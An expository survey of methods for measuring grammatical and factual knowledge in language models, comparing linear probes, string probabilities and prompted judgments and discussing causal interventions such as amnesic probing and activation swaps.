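corrected score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − random-vector score) / 0.5)

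If a probe scores 0.95 with real activations and 0.55 with random vectors, the corrected score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the random vectors give exactly 0.5, the score doesn't change.

The correction doesn't control for a probe's use of words that give the answer away. A random vector contains no information about the words in its sentence, so a probe trained on random vectors should score about 0.5 on new sentences, even if a probe trained on the real activations could rely on such words.

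The ellipsis test probably had such a shortcut. Ellipsis is the omission of repeated words, as in "Ann has two dogs and Bob has three". He et al. report that the vectors at layer 0 were enough to solve the test. A token's vector at that layer depends only on which token it is, not on its context, so the last token alone must have revealed whether the sentence was grammatical. A probe trained on layer-0 vectors would have been a better baseline, because it could have used the same clue.

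The probes were also trained on other sentences from the test sets, while the prompts and probabilities were used without such training. Li and Kim give an idea of how much this can matter. Their probes were more accurate when the training and test sentences involved the same grammatical phenomenon, by an average of 6.64% at the final punctuation mark and 14.0% at the word where the error became clear.

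In another respect, the probes had the harder task, because they had to classify single sentences while the other two methods only had to choose between the sentences of a pair. The gap of about 40 points therefore reflects several differences between the tests as well as what the model knows.

### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

Wang and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by training their probes on sentences they had damaged at random and testing them on benchmarks written by people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe ranked about 84% of BLiMP pairs correctly, compared with 78% for mean log probability. The advantage was about five points in Llama 3.2 1B but only about one point in OLMo 3 7B.

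The difference was larger when they pooled the sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on BLiMP was 0.76 with the probe and about 0.60 with probability. On CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences with acceptability labels, the AUCs were about 0.81 and 0.69.

The results for individual constructions help explain why the two measures differ. The table shows some of them for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Construction | Pairs, probability | Pairs, probe | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
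|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of words like "themselves" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Words like "ever" and "any" | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Quantifiers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Ellipsis | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The first row covers pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". String probability ranks 98% of them correctly, so there is almost no grammatical knowledge here that a probe could find and probability would miss. The AUC still rises from 0.69 with probability to 0.89 with the probe, because the probe puts unrelated sentences on a common scale.

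Hu and colleagues' theory predicts this weakness of probability, because the messages of pooled sentences differ enormously in how common they are. A gap in AUC therefore shows that the activations can provide a score that depends less on the message. This answers critics who doubted that a model could separate good sentences from bad ones without a comparison, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities miss any grammatical knowledge.

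The pairwise gaps are better evidence of missing grammar, but they too could have other causes. For example, if the two sentences in a pair that tests "ever" start with different words, the frequencies of those words may make the model rank the pair wrongly even if it has learned where "ever" can appear. A researcher could check this by leaving the first word out of each sentence's total.

For ellipsis, probability beat the probe on pairs in all six models that Wang and colleagues tested, whereas He and colleagues found ellipsis easy to detect from the last token. Training a probe on randomly damaged sentences would not teach it to use that clue. This contrast suggests that some of the success of probes trained on BLiMP comes from clues specific to BLiMP's sentences.

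Training in the opposite direction worked much better. Probes trained on BLiMP detected the random damage with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model, but this is a much easier test because the damage is so crude.

### Small models and large ones

In small models, probes can do worse than probabilities even on average. Li and Kim fitted their mass-mean probes to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested them on all 67 sets of BLiMP. They counted how often the probe gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher score, to make the comparison fair to string probability.

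Across the 25 models, the probe's accuracy on pairs ranged from 13.4 points below that of string probability to 6.89 points above it. The probe's accuracy relative to probability rose with model size (a correlation of 0.79 with log size). When the probe classified single sentences using a fixed cutoff, it generally did worse than probability did on pairs.

The averages also hide consistent differences between constructions. On some BLiMP sets the probe did better in nearly every model, and on others probability did. This consistency would be unexpected if both methods were just imperfect measures of the same information. Li and Kim conclude that the two methods complement each other, and that relying only on probabilities may underestimate what a model represents. Relying only on probes may also underestimate it, since probability did better on some sets.

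These probes were less accurate than those of Wang and colleagues. Li and Kim attribute the difference to using a simpler classifier and probing only the final layer of each model. Both choices make a high score more impressive, but also make a low score harder to interpret.

They also found that training and testing a probe on the same phenomenon helped most in small and medium-sized models, which may explain why small models did badly. If a small model represents each kind of error differently, no single direction in its activations can detect them all, even though its probabilities may still fall after each error. A larger model seems more likely to have a direction that many kinds of error share.

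### Grammar or something that goes with it?

An ungrammatical sentence is usually also less probable and less acceptable than its grammatical counterpart, so a probe might detect probability or acceptability instead of grammaticality.

Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes did substantially worse than string probability on these pairs. If they were simply better at detecting odd sentences, they should have outperformed string probability here as well as on the grammaticality tests.

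The probe's scores also correlated only moderately with mean log probability, from 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and from 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. Giving the probe the sentence's log probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve it, perhaps because the activations already contained that information. A linear probe on the last token's activations alone explained 51% to 68% of the variation in mean log probability. The same activations therefore carry information about both probability and grammaticality, and the two probes use them differently.

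Li and Kim tested this more directly by training probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and grammatical sentences from the least probable 20%. This reversed the usual link between grammaticality and probability, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule and failed on ordinary test sentences.

No model's accuracy fell by more than 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. The smallest models were again the main exception, because their probes more often stopped working after the change. For the larger models, this is strong evidence that the probes weren't just detecting probable strings.

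The evidence on acceptability is more mixed. Li and Kim collected 26 sets of sentences that differed in properties such as truth, plausibility and how easily a reader could picture the scene. Probes fitted to grammar succeeded on these sets 11.2% of the time, and probes fitted to these sets succeeded on grammar 11.5% of the time. Probes fitted to one grammar set succeeded on other grammar sets 55.9% of the time. The grammar probes therefore responded to some other properties too, but far less often than to grammar.

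To find out whether the grammar probes depended on this overlap, they removed it. If θ is the direction a grammar probe uses and φ is the direction for another property, the adjusted direction is:

θ adjusted = θ − ((θ · φ) / (φ · φ)) × φ

Suppose θ is (3, −1) and φ is (1, 1). Then θ · φ and φ · φ are both 2, so the adjusted direction is (3, −1) − (1, 1) = (2, −2). The adjustment lowers the grammar score of a sentence with centered activations of (0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 0, because its whole score came from the direction the two properties share. It raises the score of a sentence at (0.5, −1.5) from 3 to 4, so the probe still accepts that sentence.

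In the real experiment, the adjustment barely changed the grammar probes' results. To check that the method could remove a signal, Li and Kim also subtracted an average of other grammar probes' directions, and the adjusted probes could no longer detect grammaticality. They conclude that their probes respond to both grammaticality and acceptability, but mainly to grammaticality.

The subtraction can only remove properties that the researchers thought to include, and only the part of each that lies along a single direction. But another of their tests also suggests that the probes do not mainly detect implausibility. Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 points when tested on sentences that were all implausible. If they had mainly detected implausibility, they would have had trouble telling grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical nonsense.

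### Probes trained on English, tested on other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied their English-trained probes to six other languages. The table gives the percentage of Dutch and Chinese pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Model | Dutch, probability | Dutch, probe | Chinese, probability | Chinese, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75 | 69 | 59 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 77 | 65 | 69 |
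| Gemma 2 2B | 82 | 73 | 61 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86 | 84 | 62 | 75 |

On Dutch pairs, probability ranked the sentences better than the probe did in all four models. But when the researchers pooled the same sentences, the probe had the higher AUC in all four, with 0.73 against 0.63 for Gemma 2 9B. As with "themselves" in English, the probe was better at comparing unrelated sentences but not at ranking matched ones. Which method looks better therefore depends on the measure reported.

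In Russian, probability had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.47, so ungrammatical sentences got higher probabilities than grammatical ones slightly more than half the time. The Russian sentences were not paired, so the ungrammatical ones may have had more ordinary messages or wording. The probes trained on English reached 0.58 to 0.65, modestly above chance.

A probe that was never trained on Russian can't have learned Russian grammar from its training labels, so its success on Russian must depend on how the model represents Russian sentences. Cross-language results are therefore good evidence against the objection that the probe learned the task itself. They don't rule out that the probe is detecting something other than grammaticality, such as general oddness, which could also carry over from English.

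Probes trained on languages other than English transferred less well. When Wang and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.2 1B on benchmarks in the six languages, the AUC in the remaining languages was between 0.49 and 0.60. They suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text. But the English probe was also trained on a large set of randomly damaged sentences, while the others were trained on existing benchmarks, so the probes differed in the type of training data as well as the language.

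Li and Kim found that probes fitted to English lost little when applied to other languages in two Llama models, but succeeded much less often in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. Only some models, therefore, seem to develop a direction for grammaticality that works across languages, at least in a form that this simple probe can find.

### Why better trees did not mean better grammar

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, appears to contradict these results. They trained three kinds of probe to recover syntactic trees from the activations of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether models whose probes recovered more accurate trees also gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in more BLiMP pairs.

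Across all of BLiMP, the tree scores accounted for at most about 5% of the differences between models, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant. This result is unusual in the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* reports a high success rate among 147 probing studies, but notes that researchers may be more likely to publish positive results.

When Agarwal and colleagues examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant result for only one, the agreement of words like "themselves". Two of the three tree probes predicted how well models handled it. The researchers were cautious about this result because a control probe's scores also significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to recover how similar two words were according to GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, a task that requires no knowledge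 of sentence structure. With so many comparisons, an occasional match may mean little.

They also looked at the link in the tree that a model should need. To choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it helps to know that the subject is "prints", not "vase". For two difficult sets on agreement and two on questions, they recorded whether the probe found that link and whether the model ranked the pair correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

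That is about what we would expect if the outcomes were unrelated. If a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model independently ranked 60% of pairs correctly, both would succeed 36% of the time and both would fail 16% of the time, so their outcomes would match in 52% of cases.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim, because a probe for trees measures something different from a probe for grammaticality. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" have the same tree. To detect the error, a model must represent that "keys" is the subject, that it is plural, and that "is" doesn't match it. A tree probe can succeed without the last two. Agarwal and colleagues also applied their tree probes only to the grammatical sentence of each pair, so the scores don't measure how the model represented the error.

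The main comparison was also between models, most of which had fairly similar BLiMP scores. If every model used its syntactic trees to rank sentences, and all the trees were accurate enough for most pairs, small differences in tree accuracy would have little effect on the ranking. The correlation would then be close to zero even though the models used the trees. The poor match on individual sentences is harder to explain this way, because the difficult sets left plenty of room for both success and failure.

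The study shows that a high score on a tree probe does not necessarily indicate good performance on grammar tests. It remains unknown how the two kinds of information are related inside a model. In many linguistic theories, a sentence is ungrammatical because the grammar provides no structure for it. Li and Kim suggest testing for something similar in language models by checking whether tree probes fail on sentences that a grammaticality probe classifies as ungrammatical.

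### What instruction tuning does to probe scores

He and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved their models' answers to questions about grammar but hardly changed the probe scores. The difference in probe scores between base and chat versions stayed near zero in every layer. They explain this by proposing that tuning helps the model show its competence without changing it. On questions about concepts, even the prompted scores changed little.

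This fits the three model families they tested, although a probe that already scores 97% on syntax has little room to improve. Other studies have found larger changes. For example, Waldis and colleagues tested more models on a wider range of tasks and measured average gains for word forms and syntax.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found that tuning can also lower a probe's score. They tested whether models can identify who is supposed to perform an action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. A model that always picked the nearest noun would get the first sentence right and the second one wrong.

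They wrote 48 items in English, Chinese and German, and gave each one to the models in two prompt formats. They also trained probes on the activations to choose between the two people. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Prompts, base | Prompts, tuned | Probe, base | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.4 | 51.0 | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.3 | 51.0 | 81.2 | 62.5 |
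| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.2 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 66.7 |

After tuning, the probe scores fell in two models and rose in the third, while the prompted scores fell in all three, contrary to what He and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues emphasize that tuning harmed the answers more than the internal information, but this depends on the model and the measure of loss. In Qwen3 0.6B, the prompted score fell by a larger percentage than the probe score (14.1% against 11.2%) but by fewer points. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe score fell more by either measure.

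With 48 items, each item is worth about two percentage points, so the rise for Gemma comes from three items. The probe scores are also the best results across all layers and several combinations of tokens, which inflates them by an unknown amount. A probe that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of 100 independent guessing probes would typically score about 68%. Real probes on neighboring layers are not independent, so the inflation should be smaller, but the scores for Gemma and the tuned Llama model could still be largely due to chance.

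The probe scores for Qwen are too high for that explanation. The tuned Qwen3 0.6B did worst on sentences of the "promised" kind, where it answered only 25% of the questions correctly while the best probe reached 90.3%. On the same kind of sentence, the much larger Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase 58.3% of the time, while the best probe made no errors. The activations therefore seem to have distinguished the two people even when the answers followed the nearest noun.

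Tuning may have such varied effects partly because they depend on the training task. An older study, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020), examined models that read text in both directions, before and after further training on a single task. Training on CoLA, an acceptability dataset, made it much easier for a probe to detect swapped neighboring words, while training on the sentiment of movie reviews made it harder. Most of the changes were in the higher layers.

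If this also holds for newer models, the effect of instruction tuning should depend on what the tuning data contain and which layer the researchers probe, and may therefore differ between chat models. The strongest evidence that probes can beat probabilities does not cover chat models, because Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim tested only models without instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues left tuned models out because tuning changes the probabilities that models assign to text. Li and Kim wanted to avoid models that had been trained on conversations about grammar, though they acknowledge that the original training text may contain some too.

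### Comparing a trained measure with an untrained one

As Millière explains, a probe learns from labeled examples, which gives it an advantage that no choice of test set can remove. Wang and colleagues' main probe for Llama 3.1 8B had 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation vector. They set these weights by training the probe on tens of thousands of sentences, whereas mean log probability has no weights to adjust.

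Training on different errors from those in the test prevents the probe from memorizing the benchmark. But the training labels still identify the property the researchers care about. The probe can learn to ignore subject matter and rare words, because these don't separate the good training sentences from the damaged ones. String probabilities are calculated without these labels, so subject matter and rare words still affect them.

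Examples in a prompt can provide some of the same guidance. Wang and colleagues showed their models a few labeled sentences and then compared the probabilities of "Yes." and "No." for a new one. The probes were more accurate than the prompted answers on all three English benchmarks in all six models, and the smallest models' prompted answers on BLiMP were close to chance. However, these were base models, which usually do badly when prompted, and a few examples provide much less guidance than the probe's training set, so the result doesn't show that probes would beat prompts in a current instruction-tuned model.

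The comparison would be fairer if the probability method were also trained. Tjuatja and colleagues did this on a small scale by fitting corrections for length and word frequency to human ratings. A more demanding test would compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same damaged sentences but given only the probability of each token.

Such a classifier could use information that is lost in an average. Suppose an error lowers the log probability of one token by 5 in a sentence of 20 tokens. The mean falls by only 0.25, which ordinary differences in vocabulary can outweigh. A classifier given every token's probability could learn to detect the sudden drop.

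If this classifier matched the probe, the model's probabilities would contain the grammatical information, and the usual way of adding them up would lose it. If the probe still did better, that would be much stronger evidence that the activations contain grammatical information that the probabilities lack. Wang and colleagues tested adding log probability to the probe, but their test can't settle this, because they added only the average for the sentence, and the probe already had the activations as input.

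## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A probe can find a property such as grammatical number in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property to predict the next word. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running and measure how its output changes. They call this a causal intervention.

### Information a task doesn't need

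In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it, or did neither. Some networks trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

The researchers then used probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of LSTM, the probes were right 82.8% of the time with the past-only network and 82.9% with the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers held the subject's number constant instead, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%, and guessing would again give 50%.

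Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but was again nearly the same for both kinds of training. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter had nothing to do with the task, but a probe could still tell which strings contained it.

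The networks in these experiments were not language models. Tense and number help predict the next word, so a language model could improve its predictions by using them. But the experiments show that a successful probe isn't enough evidence that a model uses the information the probe finds.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for use by erasing a property from BERT's activations. If BERT then predicts words less accurately, it probably relied on the property. Their method has four steps:

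1. Train a linear probe to detect the property.
2. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

The second step is the same subtraction that Li and Kim used on their probes' directions. For an activation h and a probe with weights w, it gives:

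h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) × w

If w is (3, −1) and h is (4, 3), then w · h is 9 and w · w is 10. Subtracting 0.9 × (3, −1) from h gives h′ = (1.3, 3.9). The product w · h′ is 0 for this and every other edited vector, so this probe gives them all the same output.

Elazar and colleagues removed selected directions from BERT's last layer while the model predicted masked words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent.

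| Property | Probe | Word guesses, unedited | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

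Erasing information about the 12 broad parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 24 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 2. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT guessed "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had previously guessed "and", "of" and "a". Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by less than one point, although the probe detected phrase starts with 85.5% accuracy.

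The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. Erasing phrase boundaries had a larger effect in some middle layers, so BERT may use this information there and retain it in later layers without using it.

### Damage to other information

The row for grammatical relations shows a weakness of the method. Erasing them left BERT with 4.7% accuracy, but so did erasing random directions. The procedure had removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so probably nothing useful remained.

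A second control gives the model the correct labels and retrains its output step. Accuracy should recover if erasure removed only the property. It rose to 66.5% for broad parts of speech, above the 57.0% measured before erasure, because the label is itself a clue to the hidden word. It reached only 20.5% for grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, looked for a less destructive method. Mean projection finds one direction per label by subtracting the average activation for all other labels from the average for that label. For the broad parts of speech, it removes 12 directions, while the repeated probes remove 240. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after each kind of erasure. The words were visible in this version of the task, so the unedited model scored 94.1%.

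| Property | Repeated probes | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the repeated probes, removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so those losses aren't evidence that BERT used the property. With mean projection, removing random directions had almost no effect, but erasing the property still lowered accuracy. For grammatical relations, the loss shrank from 85 points to 15, which suggests that most of the original loss came from damage to other information. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, also passed the random-direction control in all three cases.

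### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Subject–verb agreement is a good test case because a model can't reliably choose between "goes" and "go" without using the subject's number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues hid the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave the correct form the higher probability. They erased information about number from one layer at a time, either at the subject noun or at the position of the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

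| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Probes could read the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer of BERT, but erasing it from layer 9 on made no difference, so BERT no longer depended on it there. By then the information had reached the verb's position.

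The last column also shows why a lack of effect is hard to interpret. Probes could read grammatical number at the hidden verb in the middle layers, yet erasing it there had almost no effect, probably because later layers could restore it from other words. When erasure has no effect, the model may therefore have a second source for the same information.

Lasri and colleagues tested how information about the noun's grammatical number reaches the verb by blocking attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector takes in information from the vectors of others. Performance fell by about 10 points when they blocked the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, and by up to about 40 when they blocked every token from doing so. Much of the information must therefore have passed through other words.

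Two controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. Removing random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and by almost nothing at other layers. Erasing number from nouns using the directions found for verbs also did little harm. BERT therefore seems to encode number differently in nouns and verbs, so a probe trained on one would find directions that the model doesn't use for the other.

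### Moving activations along a direction

Erasure can only show that a model does worse without some information. A researcher can also push an activation toward a different value and check whether the output changes in the expected way:

h′ = h + α × d

Here d is a direction, such as the one from singular to plural, and α sets how far the activation is moved along it. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping" with "is" hidden. If moving the activation for "cat" toward the plural makes the model prefer "are", the model was using grammatical number to choose the verb.

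Adjusting a model's activations can even correct its mistakes. Millière describes an experiment on an LSTM that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. The researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust the activations in those cases, and accuracy improved. General damage to the model can't easily explain an improvement, so this is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a loss of accuracy would be.

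Altering a model's activations can also change its behavior for properties that vary by degree. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. When they changed how strongly an activation vector encoded this bias, the model's later preferences between structures shifted accordingly. The same vectors encoded an error signal that could in theory help a model adapt to recent sentences, but the researchers found that the model did not use it when producing text.

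A large push may produce activations that no real sentence would, and that alone may change the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests how models choose between languages, controls for this with random pushes of the same size.

### Swapping activations between sentences

Taking the new value from a second sentence also keeps activations realistic. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared ways of finding a direction for such swaps on 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from SyntaxGym. Both sentences in a pair are grammatical but require different continuations. For example, "The author near the senators" needs "is", while "The authors near the senators" needs "are".

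If b and s are the activations at the same place in the two sentences, and a is a direction of length 1, the swap is:

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

If b is (2, 5), s is (−3, 1) and a is (1, 0), the result is (−3, 5). Its value along a comes from the second sentence, and the rest comes from the first.

The effect is the change in the model's preference between the two continuations:

effect = ln[(P(is) / P(are) before the swap) × (P(are) / P(is) after it)]

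If the swap lowers the probability of "is" from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.3, the effect is ln(6 × 1.5), or about 2.2. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the preference.

Arora and colleagues took some directions from ordinary probes and others from the difference between average activations. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction to make the swap produce the desired word, so the intervention might create the behavior instead of revealing how the model produces it.

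To test for this, they replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary ones, so that one kind of sentence had to lead to "dog" and the other to "give", a pattern the model was unlikely to have learned. They then subtracted the effect on this control task from the effect on the real one. The table shows average results for Pythia 1B.

| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
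| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but it could also force the model to produce arbitrary words, and it had an effect even on a newly initialized model. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence on its own. The probe's score rose slightly after the correction, which can happen because a swap may push the control words in the wrong direction. The probe's result is more informative because its directions changed the output even though nobody trained the probe to do that. This suggests that the model uses at least some of the information they carry.

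The swaps also showed that Pythia 1B learned in abrupt steps that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". Early in training, the information passed straight from the first word to the end. Later the model routed it through "has", and then through "that" as well.

### Shared mechanisms

*CausalGym* treated each construction separately. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* whether a direction found in one construction also works in others. In a filler-gap construction, a word or phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

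They studied seven such constructions in three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Using DAS, they learned swaps that made a model predict a full stop instead of an object, or the reverse. They then tested the swaps on a construction not used to learn them, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

The swaps transferred significantly better to constructions they had not been trained on than to two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, which links distant words but leaves no gap. The other compared verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that do not, such as "ran". This control had the same possible continuations as the main test, a full stop or "him", so a direction that only made full stops more likely should have worked there too. The transfer to new constructions also makes it less likely that DAS had created the behavior from nothing.

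The sharing was incomplete. Swaps transferred better when both sentences were about people or both were about things. Directions learned from one-clause sentences transferred only weakly to two-clause sentences.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked at single units, the individual numbers in the activation vectors. For each of the 67 sets in BLiMP, they found the 1% of units whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and used string probability to test the model on new pairs from the same set.

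Zeroing the chosen units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points across seven models, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing the units with their average values, which is less disruptive, also lowered accuracy more than the random control did. But the models differed greatly. The loss was 20.91 points for Gemma 3 4B and only 0.76 for DeepSeek 7B, so there is little evidence that DeepSeek depended on the chosen units.

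Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement and other constructions shared only 6% to 8%. This overlap doesn't prove a common mechanism. A stronger test would remove the units found for subject–verb agreement and check whether the model also gets worse at agreement with reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Duan et al. of how specialized units emerge during training. Duan et al. measured how selectively each unit responded to one kind of grammatical error. Removing the most selective units made grammatical sentences less predictable to the model. This suggests that the units help the model predict ordinary text. It does not necessarily mean that they help the model prefer grammatical sentences, because removing them might make ungrammatical sentences less predictable by the same amount.

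### The general grammaticality direction

No unit in any of the seven models was among the top 1% for all 67 BLiMP sets. This is compatible with Li and Kim's finding that a single direction can detect many kinds of error, because a direction can combine small contributions from many units.

There seems to be no published experiment showing that pushing a model's activations along the general grammaticality direction changes either string probabilities or explicit judgments, so it is unclear whether models use this direction. Li and Kim adjusted their probes in several ways but did not report changing the activations of a running model. The interventions on agreement and filler-gap constructions don't settle this, because they changed properties such as the subject's number rather than grammaticality in general.

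Such an experiment is also limited in what it could show, because a left-to-right model assigns a probability to every word of a sentence, and to the full stop, before it computes the activation at the full stop. Changing that activation can't affect the sentence's probability. Similarly, in "The keys to the cabinet is", the word "is" reveals the error, but the model computes the activation at "is" after it has given the word its probability.

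Li and Kim used the final layer, which narrows the possibilities further because a token's vector there affects only the prediction of the next token. A researcher would have to edit an earlier layer to change how the model treats later text.

A model could still use the direction to predict what follows an error. Sinha and colleagues found that ungrammatical sentences in the context made models more likely to prefer further ungrammatical ones, so models do respond to earlier errors in some way. A researcher could push the activations of a correct sentence toward "ungrammatical" in a middle layer and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to further errors. The researcher could also test explicit judgments by checking whether the same push makes the model more likely to call the sentence ungrammatical.

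The second test would need care over where the direction is measured and applied. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* uses a similar method to test how properties such as factuality affect a model's acceptability ratings. It warns that just before the model answers, a property's direction partly encodes the number the model is about to write, so pushing the model along that direction can raise the rating whatever the property means. A grammaticality direction measured at that point might likewise encode little more than the answer "yes". Editing the model's activations only at the sentence's tokens, before the question appears, would reduce this risk.

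## Why can the three methods disagree about one model?

The three methods measure a model at different points: a probe uses its activations, a string probability its predictions for the sentence itself, and an explicit judgment its predictions after a question. If one method suggests that a model knows "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" is right and another suggests that it doesn't, there are five main possibilities:

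1. The activations distinguish the good sentence from the bad one, but the difference hardly affects the model's output.
2. The output reflects the difference, but other influences outweigh it.
3. The model applies the rule when it continues a text but not when it answers a question.
4. The model answers questions about the rule correctly but doesn't follow it in its own writing.
5. The method is at fault, for example because the probe learned a shortcut from its training labels.

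### Information that doesn't reach the output

Even information in a model's last layer may have no effect on its probabilities. The softmax depends only on the differences between the tokens' scores, so raising every score by 3 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A probe could therefore detect a part of the activation vector that raises every token's score equally and so doesn't affect the output.

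Li and Kim's probes beat string probability on some BLiMP sets. Li and Kim suggest that this is because some grammatical information never reaches the model's output, but the probes were also trained on labeled sentences, which could also explain the result.

The most detailed search for hidden information concerns facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question, according to a given scoring method:

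K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

A model fully knows the answer to a question if K is 1 for every wording of the question. An external scoring method can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

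They scored each answer with all three methods, using its probability after the question, the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, and a linear probe. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
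|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly.

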